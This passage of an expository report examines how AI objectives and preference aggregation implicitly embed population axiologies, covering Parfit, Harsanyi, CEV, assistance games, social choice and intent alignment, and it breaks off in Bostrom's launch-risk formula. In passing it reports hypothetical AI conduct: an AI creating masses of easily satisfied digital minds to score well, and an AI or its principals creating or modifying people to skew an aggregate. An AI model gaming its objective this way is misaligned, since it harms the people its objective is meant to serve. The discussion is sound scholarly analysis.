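# Implicit population ethics in AI objectives and preference aggregation

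## What a population axiology is and how an AI objective comes to contain one

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. A couple face such a choice when they consider having a child, and a government faces one when it sets climate policy. The central concept is a population axiology, which Hilary Greaves defines in *Population axiology* (2017) as an ordering of states of affairs from better to worse, including states in which different numbers of people are ever born. The ordering is timeless, meaning that it compares whole histories of the world, past and future, rather than the populations alive on a given date.

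Designers build or train an AI system to do well on an objective, which is a function or rule such as a utility, reward, loss or welfare function. If the objective ranks futures that contain different people, it also ranks populations, so it has a population axiology. If no designer chose that axiology, it is an implicit population axiology.

### Welfare and kinds of choice

A person's welfare is how well their life goes for them. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, use the word for the whole life, not a moment within it. They also warn that "units" of welfare are an illustrative simplification, and that nobody can measure welfare so precisely. Every welfare number below is also such a simplification.

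In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) distinguishes three kinds of choice. In a Same People Choice, exactly the same people will ever live, whatever the chooser does. A Same Number Choice changes who will live but not how many, and a Different Number Choice changes both. Same People Choices are fixed-population choices, and the other two kinds are variable-population choices.

A theory that works well for a fixed population does not settle how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Suppose someone has decided that, among outcomes containing the same people, the best is the one with the most welfare. As Greaves points out, this person still has to decide whether "most" means the largest total, the highest average or some compromise between them. These rules all give the same ranking when the population is fixed, but they can rank outcomes differently when the number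 of people changes.

### The main views

Let N be the number of people who ever live in an outcome and Q their average welfare.

On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, or the number of people times their average welfare (N × Q). A world of 100 people at welfare 10 is as good as a world of 200 people at welfare 5, since both sum to 1,000. Welfare counts the same whether it is added by improving an existing person's life or by creating a new person. Chappell and colleagues note that creating a person at level 100 is therefore better, on this view, than improving an existing person's life from level 1 to level 100, because the first adds 100 to the total and the second adds 99. The total view also needs a zero point, the welfare level at which an added life leaves the total unchanged. Philosophers usually place it where a life becomes worth living, but preferences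 alone don't determine that level.

On the average view, the value of an outcome is its average welfare, Q. A new life improves the world only if it is better than the existing average, and a good life below that average makes the world worse. This leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding a miserable life can be better than adding a larger number of good ones. Suppose ten people have welfare 8. Adding twenty people at 5, all with lives worth living, lowers the average to 6. Adding one person at −5, whose life is worse than no life at all, lowers it only to about 6.8.

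Critical-level views also sum welfare, but a new life makes an outcome better only if its welfare exceeds a critical level c. The value of an outcome is N × (Q − c). As *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) observes, the total view is the special case in which c is zero. Defenders of critical-level views generally want c to be positive, so that lives barely worth living do not count as improvements. But a positive c is another way to reach the Sadistic Conclusion. If c is 6, adding the twenty people at 5 subtracts 20 from the value of the world, while adding the one person at −5 subtracts only 11. Variable value views behave like the total view when the population is small and like the average view when it is large.

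Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argued that only an act's effects on people matter morally, and that unborn people are not a special kind of people whom an act could affect. His later slogan, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people", became famous. Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality and thinks it is the most common intuition about population. On this view, the joy or trouble a new person brings to others counts, but the goodness of the new person's own life does not.

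Person-affecting views differ over whose welfare counts, so no single formula covers them all. Presentism values an outcome by summing the welfare of only the people who exist now. Necessitarianism counts only the people who will exist whichever option the chooser takes. Other versions count every life but treat outcomes with different populations as incomparable. Many people drawn to neutrality also accept an asymmetry, on which creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is not good. Some philosophers use "person-affecting" more broadly and allow that existence can benefit a person. Chappell and colleagues remark that such a view can coincide with the total view, so this report uses the term in the narrower sense.

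### SMALL and LARGE

A simple example shows how these views differ. The outcome SMALL contains ten people, all of whom exist now, at welfare 8. The outcome LARGE contains the same ten people at welfare 7 and twenty new people at welfare 5. Everyone in both outcomes has a life worth living.

| View | Value of an outcome | SMALL | LARGE | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × Q | 80 | 170 | LARGE |
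| Average | Q | 8 | 5.67 | SMALL |
| Critical level c | N × (Q − c) | 80 − 10c | 170 − 30c | LARGE only if c is below 4.5 |
| Presentism | Sum for people who exist now | 80 | 70 | SMALL |

Necessitarianism gives the same figures as presentism here, since the ten existing people are also the only ones who live in both outcomes. The average view and presentism both rank SMALL higher, but for unrelated reasons. The average view does so because the new people pull the average down. If they lived at welfare 9, the average in LARGE would be 8.33, and the average view would rank LARGE higher. Presentism would still rank SMALL higher, because the ten existing people would still have lost a point each. How an objective ranks a single pair of outcomes is therefore weak evidence about which axiology it contains.

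The best-known objection to the total view starts from comparisons like this one and makes the large population larger. It leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. SMALL has a total welfare of 80, so the total view ranks 801 people at welfare 0.1 above it. Parfit compares the vast population to a heap of bottles that each hold one drop of milk but together may contain the greatest mass of milk. A positive critical level c blocks this form of the conclusion but allows a similar one, because enough lives just above c will outweigh any number of excellent ones. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, arguing that people's intuitions are unreliable for very large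 numbers, or that people picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad life when by definition it is a good one. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* reports that Parfit's judgement remains the dominant one in moral philosophy. Rejecting the total view does not easily solve the problem, because Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved that no population axiology can satisfy all of several very plausible conditions.

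Person-affecting views have their own difficulty, the non-identity problem. Parfit points out that if a person's parents had conceived a month earlier or later, that person would never have existed, because a different child would have grown from different cells. Large policies alter whom people marry and when they conceive, so after about three centuries a community may contain nobody who would have been born whichever policy was chosen. Suppose a community depletes its resources, which makes life slightly better for three centuries and then much worse for many more. The people living in those later centuries would not have existed if the community had conserved, and their lives are worth living, so the choice is worse for none of them. If what is bad must be bad for someone, there is no objection to depletion, and Parfit finds that very hard to believe. He holds that a great fall in the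 quality of life is bad, and just as bad as it would be if the same people were going to live either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the reasoning to climate policy, where strong action today would mostly bring different and better-off people into existence and would make few particular future people better off. A minority of philosophers accept that such choices are not wrong, at least in some personal decisions about having children.

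### Why ranking outcomes means ranking populations

An AI objective in the strict sense assigns every outcome a value, and these values rank the outcomes. Some of the outcomes that a powerful system can bring about differ in who lives or how many live. The ranking includes those outcomes too, so whatever produced it has also ranked SMALL against LARGE.

An objective with no term for new people still contains a population axiology, because it ranks outcomes that differ only in new people as equally good. This ranking is hard to defend. Greaves, following Broome, considers the principle that adding a person always leaves the world exactly as good as before. Under this principle, adding someone at welfare 5 is as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same person at welfare 100. It follows that the two additions are equally good, although the person is better off at 100.

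*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives examples closer to present practice, including a decision support system that helps a health service allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money. Implicitly or explicitly, such a system trades off the life span, quality of life and fertility of many people. If the system must choose between a young patient who may go on to have children and an old one who will not, its designer has to decide whose life-years it counts. Counting only the patients' life-years gives the possible children no weight, while counting the children's as well makes the young patient's claim far stronger. The designer must choose one of these rules even without having heard of population ethics.

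Learning the objective from human guidance does not remove these problems either. Eckersley concludes that they persist as long as the learned objective is mathematically a utility function or a complete ordering. Human supervisors face the same conflicts when they compare pairs of outcomes, and their answers carry those conflicts into the objective.

An AI system's objective can leave some outcomes unranked, and such an objective may contain no complete population axiology. The system must still do something when one action leads to SMALL and another to LARGE. Eckersley, who favours objectives with built-in uncertainty, calls this the largest difficulty with them. The fallbacks he lists include doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and treating the unranked options as equally good. Each produces one population or the other. If the system does nothing, the outcome is whichever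 population inaction leads to, and if it asks a human, the outcome depends on that human's view of population.

The central claim is that an objective has a population axiology if it ranks outcomes with different populations, and still needs a rule for acting if it does not. This does not require the system to hold moral beliefs. The claim matters very little for a chess program, which cannot change who is born, but it matters more as a system's influence grows. Fixed prohibitions change little, because a rule against killing or deceiving removes certain options and the objective ranks the rest.

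### Three tests

An objective may run to millions of learned parameters, and its axiology is then not open to inspection. What one can do is put pairs of outcomes to it and see which it ranks higher. Three comparisons bring out most of the differences between the views:

- **Addition.** Add a person and leave everyone else exactly as they were. Here the starting point is SMALL, and the new person has welfare 5.
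- **Replacement.** Replace people with happier ones. Here the ten lives in SMALL end early, which halves their lifetime welfare to 4, and ten new people live at 9.
- **Ending.** End the population painlessly. Here ten people at 8 would have had ninety descendants at 5. Instead everyone dies without pain, the ten lives reach only 6, and no descendants follow.

| Test | Total | Average | Critical level c | Presentism |
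|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Better (85 against 80) | Worse (7.73 against 8) | Better if c is below 5 | No difference (80 against 80) |
| Replacement | Better (130 against 80) | Worse (6.5 against 8) | Better if c is below 5 | Worse (40 against 80) |
| Ending | Worse (60 against 530) | Better (6 against 5.3) | Better if c is above about 5.2 | Worse (60 against 80) |

The addition test shows whether an objective gives a new life value of its own and where the threshold lies. The test is worth repeating with a miserable life, because a strict presentist sum does not change when the new person has a welfare of −5, whereas an objective that includes the asymmetry scores the outcome lower. In Parfit's everyday version, a couple could have a child whose life would be well worth living, and the birth would be neither better nor worse for anyone else. People disagree about whether the couple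 has any moral reason to have the child.

Replacement tests whether an objective values particular people or only the welfare in their lives. The total view favours replacement in this case because the new lives more than make up for the lost years. The average view opposes it only if the average covers everyone who ever lives. If the average covers only the people alive after the act, it rises from 8 to 9. Parfit called this version absurd because it implies that it would be better to kill everyone except the most ecstatic. A designer who computes average satisfaction over current users has written something close to it. In a gentler form of the test, ten people at 9 are born in place of ten others who would have lived at 8. The total, average and critical-level views all favour the happier group. A person-affecting view may rank neither group above the other, which is the non-identity problem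 again.

The ending test shows how much of the future's value belongs to people who do not yet exist. The ending is a loss of 470 on the total view but only 20 on presentism, which counts just the years taken from the ten people alive. An AI with a presentist objective would therefore accept a far higher risk of extinction in exchange for benefits now. On the average view, the ending is an improvement here because the descendants would have lived below the average, but it would not be if they were happier. The simple form of the asymmetry can also favour an empty world. Chappell and colleagues describe a world in which nearly everyone has an excellent life and a few people have a rare disease that makes life not worth living. If good new lives count for nothing and bad ones count against a world, it would be better for nobody to exist.

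### Why designers rarely notice

The differences vanish when the population is fixed. If every outcome contains the same n people, the total view ranks outcomes by n × Q, the average view by Q and a critical-level view by n × (Q − c). All three increase with Q, so they give the same ranking. Presentism also gives this ranking if all n people exist now. A developer could test an objective on thousands of such cases without learning which of the four views it contains. The difference would appear only later, when the system faced a choice that changed the population.

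Most proposals for AI objectives begin with a fixed set of people. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) starts with one human, Harriet, and one robot, Robbie, who learns her preferences. It then suggests that a machine could in principle learn eight billion preference models, one for each person now alive. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises the reliance on preferences, describes the common assumption that a system with several human principals, the people on whose behalf it acts, should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. This formula takes the principals as given and does not include the system's own effect on who will exist.

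Disputes about whose preferences should count in AI training can also take place entirely within a fixed population. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers and fit a reward model to them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a study of the PRISM dataset of such preferences, argues that combining everyone's feedback into a single reward model treats users unfairly and can erase minority views. It proposes wider participation and more personalised outputs, both of which concern people who already exist and can take part.

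Ordinary moral habits make the gap harder to see. Parfit observes that most moral thinking concerns Same People Choices, in which "worse" and "worse for someone" amount to the same thing. A designer who considers only benefits and harms to particular people will seldom go wrong in these choices, and will have little reason to ask what the objective implies in others. Eckersley suggests in a footnote that methods which pool the preferences of existing agents may already commit a system to a more person-affecting ethics, and could lead to what he calls a "dictatorship of the present".

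## Counting only the preferences of people who exist now

Many proposals for AI objectives start with people's preferences and combine them into one ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that the technical case for doing so usually rests on John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from welfare economics. The theorem and most of the proposals take a list of people as given. If the list contains only people alive today, possible people count only as much as people alive today want them to.

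### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955) published the theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns a group of N people and a single ranking that represents the group's judgement. Both the people and the group rank lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. There are three premises:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are conditions of consistency. Anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.
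- The group's ranking satisfies the same axioms.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function U is a weighted sum of the individual ones:

U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + a_N u_N(x) + b

Here x is an outcome, uᵢ is the utility function of person i, aᵢ is that person's weight and b is a constant. The result is fairly robust. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a group ranking that departs only slightly from unanimity is still close to a weighted sum. However, the theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs about how likely the outcomes are, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out. It does not determine the weights, and a weight can be zero.

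*Measure of Morality* (2025) states the theorem for a fixed population, numbered 1 to n, and gives each person a utility function over all social states. Everyone in the population must therefore have a utility in every outcome, including outcomes in which they never exist. The weights are also the same in every outcome, so a designer who relies on the theorem cannot give people a weight of one where they exist and zero where they do not.

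Suppose SMALL contains ten existing people at welfare 8, and LARGE contains the same ten at welfare 7 plus twenty new people at welfare 5. If the list consists of the ten existing people, each wants only their own welfare, and the weights are equal, the sum is 80 for SMALL and 70 for LARGE. Both sums have ten terms, so the twenty new people add nothing to the value of LARGE. To give them terms, a designer would first have to decide what utility they have in SMALL, where they do not exist. Harsanyi's premises do not specify this utility, and extensions of the theorem to variable populations need extra premises to do so.

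### Mennen's application to a superintelligence

In the forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen applied the theorem to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He was writing for readers who disliked adding up utilities and wanted the AI to value something else as well, such as equality. He replaced Harsanyi's premise about indifference with two others: the AI must prefer A to B if every person does, and there must be at least one pair of options on which everyone has the same preference.

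Mennen then showed that these lead back to Harsanyi's premise. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but the AI prefers B. Suppose also that everyone prefers a third option, C, to a fourth, D. The first of two lotteries gives C with a small probability and A otherwise, while the second gives D with the same small probability and B otherwise. Everyone prefers the first lottery, since they are indifferent between A and B. But if the probability of C or D is small enough, the AI will choose the second lottery to get B, even though everyone prefers the first. Mennen concluded that a separate term for equality carries this risk and that designers should leave it out.

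The same reasoning counts against a separate term for future people. If the list contains only the ten people in SMALL, an AI that also gave full weight to the twenty new people's welfare would choose LARGE, by 170 to 80, even though all ten people on the list would have preferred SMALL. On Mennen's premises an AI should never make such a choice, yet on the total view it is the right one. Respecting the unanimous preferences of present people lets them decide who will exist, though respect for unanimity looks harmless when the population is fixed.

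A commenter objected that the post assumed a fixed collection of agents with fixed preferences, and Mennen added a note accepting the point but defending the assumption. He thought an AI should be dynamically consistent, meaning that it should not make plans today that will conflict with its own objective tomorrow. An objective that gained a new term with every birth would create such conflicts, so Mennen thought the AI should draw its values from a fixed population, "such as the people alive now". He added that a changing population would give people, and possibly the AI, incentives to create, destroy and modify others to make the aggregate more favourable.

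These reasons support using a fixed list of people, but they do not favour any particular list. A list of everyone alive in 1900 would also be fixed. The preferences of the people on the list can still change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people's preferences are unstable and influenced by the AI systems they use, and that a system can achieve compliance by shaping what people want. What people want for their descendants could change in the same way.

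### Proposals that pool living people

Mennen's title refers to coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would then act where those wishes agree. He describes this as an initial procedure, which could rewrite or replace itself if people turned out to want that.

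The inputs are the wishes of "those billions now in existence". Yudkowsky wrote that he also valued the trillions or more of lives the future might hold, and that these might seem to outweigh the six billion people then alive. But he thought the living carried the "seed complexity" of that future and had a right to make at least some of the key decisions. In his view, the programmers should start from humanity as it is and let the majority volition decide whether to admit anyone else, such as chimpanzees, in the next round.

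His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, specifies "currently existing humans". It leaves out other mammals because including them might build in an error, whereas people's extrapolated volitions can still protect animals if doing so is right. It leaves out the dead because the living are a simple group that everyone can agree on without bargaining, and because the dead will not be there to object. It includes infants and uncontacted tribes, although they have no power over the project, partly because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes.

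The page has no entry for people not yet born, and these reasons support both including and excluding them. Like the dead, they cannot protest or withdraw their support, but like infants, many of them will live in the resulting future. In a comment on the page, a reader imagines a woman with many children who claims weight for future generations. The reader lists this among many possible claims and doubts that any of them is an obvious point of agreement.

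Yudkowsky did see a danger to people whom the AI's principals might create. In the 2004 essay, he imagines a majority voting to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them, a rule that harms none of the selfish people who vote for it. Arbital describes a similar case and proposes a safeguard in which the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors would approve or reject the result. If they rejected it, the process would run again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power. This might well protect the created beings, but only people alive now would have a vote.

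Assistance games use observed behaviour to learn what people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over those preferences and updates it as the human acts, so it has a reason to watch and learn before committing to a course of action. Russell's *Human Compatible* extends the idea to a separate preference model for each living person. People who have not been born have no behaviour for the robot to observe. Eckersley names this method in his footnote on pooling the preferences of existing agents.

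According to Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Russell holds that human preferences already include concern for animals, and that it is hard to justify building a machine that cares more about animals than humans do. A defender of assistance games could say the same about future people. Moret replies to Russell that an AI that extrapolated only the volitions of men, or of one company's chief executive, might treat everyone else well, but nobody should have to rely on that. This comparison is stronger for future people who will exist whatever the AI does than for people the AI never creates, since the latter are never there to be treated badly.

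A third family of proposals relies on voting or deliberation. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from a "stakeholder population" of people who will be affected by an AI system, which could include people not yet born. They discuss consulting stakeholders through methods such as representative samples, citizens' assemblies and elected representatives, all of which require people who can answer or vote. They suggest that small children and animals might need others to represent them, and a designer could also arrange for someone to represent future generations.

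*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary training on human feedback also aggregates the preferences of annotators, the people who judge a model's answers. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative. Future people's interests can affect that score only by changing an annotator's choice. Borda scores also favour broadly acceptable answers over those with both strong support and strong opposition, so a minority of annotators who care intensely about distant generations may have little effect on the result.

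*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives procedures that maximise the sum of people's utilities within limits, such as a cap on the harm to any individual or group. It applies them to human preferences over kidney allocation, charitable food distribution and other cases. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that developers may need to consult affected populations periodically, for example by voting, and update a model's behaviour to match. Repeated votes would include new people as they grew up, but earlier votes might already have influenced which people were born.

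### Standing comes before aggregation

All these procedures need a list of participants before they begin. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of such a system into three decisions: standing (whose values count), measurement (how the system identifies those values), and aggregation (how it combines them). He argues that designers must make all three at the outset and cannot "let the AI figure it out". A group can vote on who may vote, but somebody has to choose the voters for that first ballot. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

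Yudkowsky suggests that humanity's extrapolated volition could later widen the set of those whose preferences count, but it could do so only if the people already included wanted it to. Baum thinks this puts future generations at particular risk, and that the stakes are enormous because the Earth may remain habitable for a few billion years. He quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 took it as self-evident that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of people "presently members of the body politic".

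Baum offers the remark as an example of giving future generations no value. This slightly overstates it, because the remark concerns whose preferences a government reflects, and those people may want their government to provide for the future. Unlike a government, which later voters can replace, a powerful AI system may have an objective that people born later have no way to change.

Kevin Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, side with the 2020 paper against Conitzer and colleagues. They argue that combining people's judgements cannot replace moral theory, because it moves the moral choices, including who has standing, into the design of the procedure, where they are often harder to see.

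### The argument, premise by premise

The case that these objectives favour the present can be put as a short argument:

1. The objective ranks outcomes only by the preferences of the members of a set S.
2. S contains only people who exist now.
3. Therefore, the welfare of a possible person affects the ranking only as far as members of S have preferences about it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. Harsanyi's theorem and an idea of fairness both support the claim that only preferences count. Yudkowsky writes that programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and programmers who add their own concern for future people to the objective give themselves a larger vote. The alternative is to write a moral view directly into the objective, for example that the AI should maximise the welfare of all sentient beings. That gives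 future people weight even if nobody now alive cares about them, but it imposes the view on those who disagree.

The reasons for counting only existing people are mostly practical and political. Living people can answer questions, and they can obstruct a project that ignores them. These are good reasons to consult them, but they do not show that the interests of people born later matter less.

The conclusion is also weaker than presentism, which counts the welfare of people who exist now. These objectives count those people's preferences, which can be about lives other than their own. The table shows the equally weighted sum of utilities for the ten people in SMALL under four different sets of preferences.

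| What each of the ten people wants | SMALL | LARGE | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own welfare | 80 | 70 | SMALL |
| Their own welfare, plus 2% of the new people's total welfare | 80 | 90 | LARGE |
| The greatest total welfare | 800 | 1,700 | LARGE |
| The greatest average welfare | 80 | 56.7 | SMALL |

The aggregation method is the same in every row. Its results match presentism if people care only about themselves, the total view if they all hold the total view, and the average view if they all hold the average view. Eckersley was therefore right to write only that pooling "may" commit designers to person-affecting views. The population axiology of such an objective depends on the people whose preferences it counts, and could change if different people were counted.

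Even weak concern for others can add up to a large weight when preferences are summed. In the 2% row, each person gives the new people's welfare only a fiftieth of the weight they give their own, but ten such preferences add up to a fifth of full weight. Among eight billion people, much weaker concern would be enough to give new people full weight. Some designers will regard this as double counting and will want to remove preferences about other people's lives before adding up the rest. This would leave only preferences about one's own life, making the objective close to presentism whatever people believe about the future.

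Careful reflection doesn't guarantee a result that favours future people either. Baum cites the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that bringing people into existence can harm them but cannot benefit them, and that humanity should therefore die out. Baum uses this example to question whether idealised values are always better than ordinary ones. If enough people came to share Benatar's view on reflection, an AI following their extrapolated volition might bring about human extinction.

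### Do people care enough about their descendants?

One objection is that people care about those who come after them. Parents make sacrifices for their children, and many people want humanity to flourish long after their own deaths. If an AI satisfies these preferences, future people may do well without having standing themselves. Baum accepts a version of this argument for children, whose exclusion may not matter much as long as their parents have standing.

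The reply is that people's concern for future generations weakens the further away those generations are. Someone who would give up a great deal for a grandchild may feel very little for a stranger born in a thousand years. If concern halved with each generation, less than a thousandth would remain after ten generations. Baum cites research on time preference, which typically finds that people value future events and future generations less than the present.

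The evidence on how much less people care about future people is poor. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which measured discount rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At a negative rate, future gains matter more than present ones, and at an infinite rate they do not matter at all. Some of the variation came from what was at stake, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from how the rates were measured. Rates for money and health are also only indirect evidence of how much people care about strangers in the distant future. Still, the spread shows that a designer's choice of measurement method could determine how much the future counts. It also matters whether the AI follows people's feelings or their principles, because people who feel less concern for distant generations may still believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live.

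Eckersley's phrase "dictatorship of the present" has an exact meaning in economics. Graciela Chichilnisky's *An Axiomatic Approach to Sustainable Development* (1996) examined rules for ranking endless sequences of welfare levels, one for each generation. A rule is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one sequence above another, there is some generation after which the welfare levels in both sequences could be changed in any way without reversing the ranking. Chichilnisky proposed that an acceptable rule should not have this property. Eckersley takes the term from Geir Asheim's *Intergenerational Equity* (2010), a survey of such conditions.

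An objective that counts only the welfare of living people fits the definition of dictatorship of the present, because nothing that happens after their deaths affects it. An objective that counts their preferences may not fit. If they care about every later generation without limit, the ranking depends on the distant future, even though the living still make every decision. Chichilnisky's framework also assigns one welfare level to each generation, regardless of its size, so a rule can avoid dictatorship of the present without determining how many people there should be.

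### Could future people's preferences count?

A designer might respond by giving future people standing. Baum notes that this is difficult in practice because nobody can survey, observe or scan people who do not exist. A logical problem also arises when the decision itself determines who those people will be.

Suppose people vote between SMALL and LARGE. The ten existing people prefer SMALL, where their welfare is higher, and the twenty new people, who have good lives in LARGE, would prefer LARGE. SMALL wins by ten votes to none if the voters are the people who would exist in SMALL, but LARGE wins by twenty votes to ten if they are the people who would exist in LARGE. The result therefore depends on which population the designer consults.

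One response is to count the preferences of everyone who would exist after the AI acts. Moret warns that an AI with this objective could create vast numbers of digital minds whose preferences are very easy to satisfy. These preferences would outweigh those of humans and animals, and the AI would score well by satisfying them.

Another option is to count everyone who could possibly exist. This restores a fixed list, but it requires assigning people a utility in outcomes where they never live. Baum illustrates the difficulty with posthumans, or technologically enhanced successors to humans. He supposes that humanity, on reflection, prefers to remain human. If posthumans have standing, the AI could balance their desire to come into existence against that preference. But if humans stay as they are, no posthumans will ever exist to have the desire. A supporter of the total view can say that the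 world has lost the welfare they would have had, but that judgement doesn't depend on the AI having left any preference unsatisfied.

The designer could also count only those future people who will exist whichever option the AI chooses. This is coherent, but for large decisions it leaves out nearly everyone in the distant future, because Parfit's argument about the timing of conception implies that different policies soon lead to entirely different people.

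Moret proposes including new beings as soon as they exist. The AI follows the extrapolated volitions of all sentient beings currently alive and updates the list after each action. Those already on the list decide which beings to create, knowing that the new beings' volitions will also count. Moret argues that this removes the incentive to create easily satisfied minds and protects beings who would otherwise suffer, because their own volitions would count against the suffering once they existed.

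The procedure is coherent, but it still leaves population choices to the people who exist when those choices are made. Beings whom the AI never creates have no say, however good their lives would have been. The objective also changes as the population does, which Mennen wanted to avoid. Existing people would therefore have a reason to create newcomers who agree with them.

This leaves representation by proxy, which Baum considers perhaps the only way to measure the values of beings who do not yet exist. A proxy for future generations could reasonably ask for clean air and a stable climate, since almost anyone who comes to exist will want them. It is much less clear whether the proxy should ask for more people or fewer. Future people cannot settle that question, because the answer determines which people will exist, so the proxy would have to rely on its own population axiology.

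## AI that does what its present users and owners want

Today's AI systems carry out requests from particular people and organisations, their principals, rather than pooling the preferences of humanity. They do so within limits that developers set out in guiding documents. A widely used account of doing this well is intent alignment. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. He called this property "intent alignment" in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research.

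### What the definition leaves open

Christiano's definition concerns an AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to buy what that person wanted. Christiano also separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is.

The definition therefore contains no view about populations. Suppose an intent-aligned AI can bring about either SMALL, in which only the ten existing people live, or LARGE, in which those ten are slightly worse off and twenty new people also live. It tries to bring about whichever its operator wants.

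Most operators have never considered such a choice. Christiano expects an aligned AI to clarify its operator's wishes, and to decide whether to ask by weighing how much the decision matters to the operator against how annoying the question would be. This works well for everyday decisions such as buying groceries. But an operator may care very little about a side effect on who will be born, and then the AI has no reason to ask about it. The AI instead acts on the operator's other wishes, and the resulting population is a by-product of them.

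### Does it amount to a person-affecting ethics?

There is a simple argument that intent alignment works like a person-affecting view in practice. An AI's principals are people alive now, or bodies such as companies and governments that living people run. They mostly ask for things for themselves and people they know, and nobody asks for anything for people who may never exist. If so, AI systems that do what their principals want will serve existing people, and the good lives that new people might have will not affect what the systems do.

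It is hard to deny that an AI's principals, its users and owners, are people alive now. The dead keep some influence through wills and the founding deeds of charities, but living trustees interpret those documents. People who do not yet exist can become principals only if they are born.

The claim about what principals ask for is plausible for individuals, who are seldom thinking about future generations when they want help with a computer program or a holiday. It is less plausible for organisations. A baby-food company wants more babies because it wants more customers, so an AI aligned with the company might favour a larger population without giving any weight to the babies' welfare. Neither a person-affecting view nor the total view values births for the customers they provide.

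The claim that nobody asks on behalf of possible people has apparent exceptions. A couple may ask an AI to help them conceive. A government that wants more births may ask for a tax policy that encourages them. A principal who holds the total view may ask an AI to make the future population as large and as happy as possible.

Only the last of these is a clear counterexample. Person-affecting views count the joy that a child brings to its parents, so they can approve of the couple's request. The government may want more workers to support its pensioners, who are already alive. One test is whether the principal would still want the births if they didn't benefit existing people. Some parents and governments would, and a principal who holds the total view certainly would, as long as the new lives were good enough. An AI aligned with that principal would choose LARGE over SMALL.

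Few principals hold the total view, but intent alignment does not give all principals equal influence. Each AI follows its own principal, so one billionaire who holds the total view and runs thousands of AI agents might affect future population size more than millions of users who never think about population size.

The argument therefore describes a likely tendency that depends on the principals' wishes and would change with them. Calling this tendency "person-affecting" is also generous, because presentism counts everyone who exists now, whereas an intent-aligned AI serves people other than its principals only as far as the principals want it to. Intent alignment also doesn't include the asymmetry, so it would give an AI no reason to avoid creating miserable people if its principal did not mind.

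### How much risk existing people should accept

Considering only existing people can greatly change a decision. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out when humanity should launch superintelligence if the only aim is to benefit people alive now. He adopted this stance for analysis and left the impersonal perspective, which also considers possible future generations, for future work. In online discussion of the paper, he said he would not endorse the stance all things considered. His results show what risks an AI might take if its principals cared only about the length and quality of existing people's lives, although the paper is not about intent alignment.

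Bostrom's simplest model has two options: launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching also has a probability x of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

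(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. With a constant yearly risk m, life expectancy is 1/m, so launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if (1 − x)q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀. Rearranging gives

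x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀)

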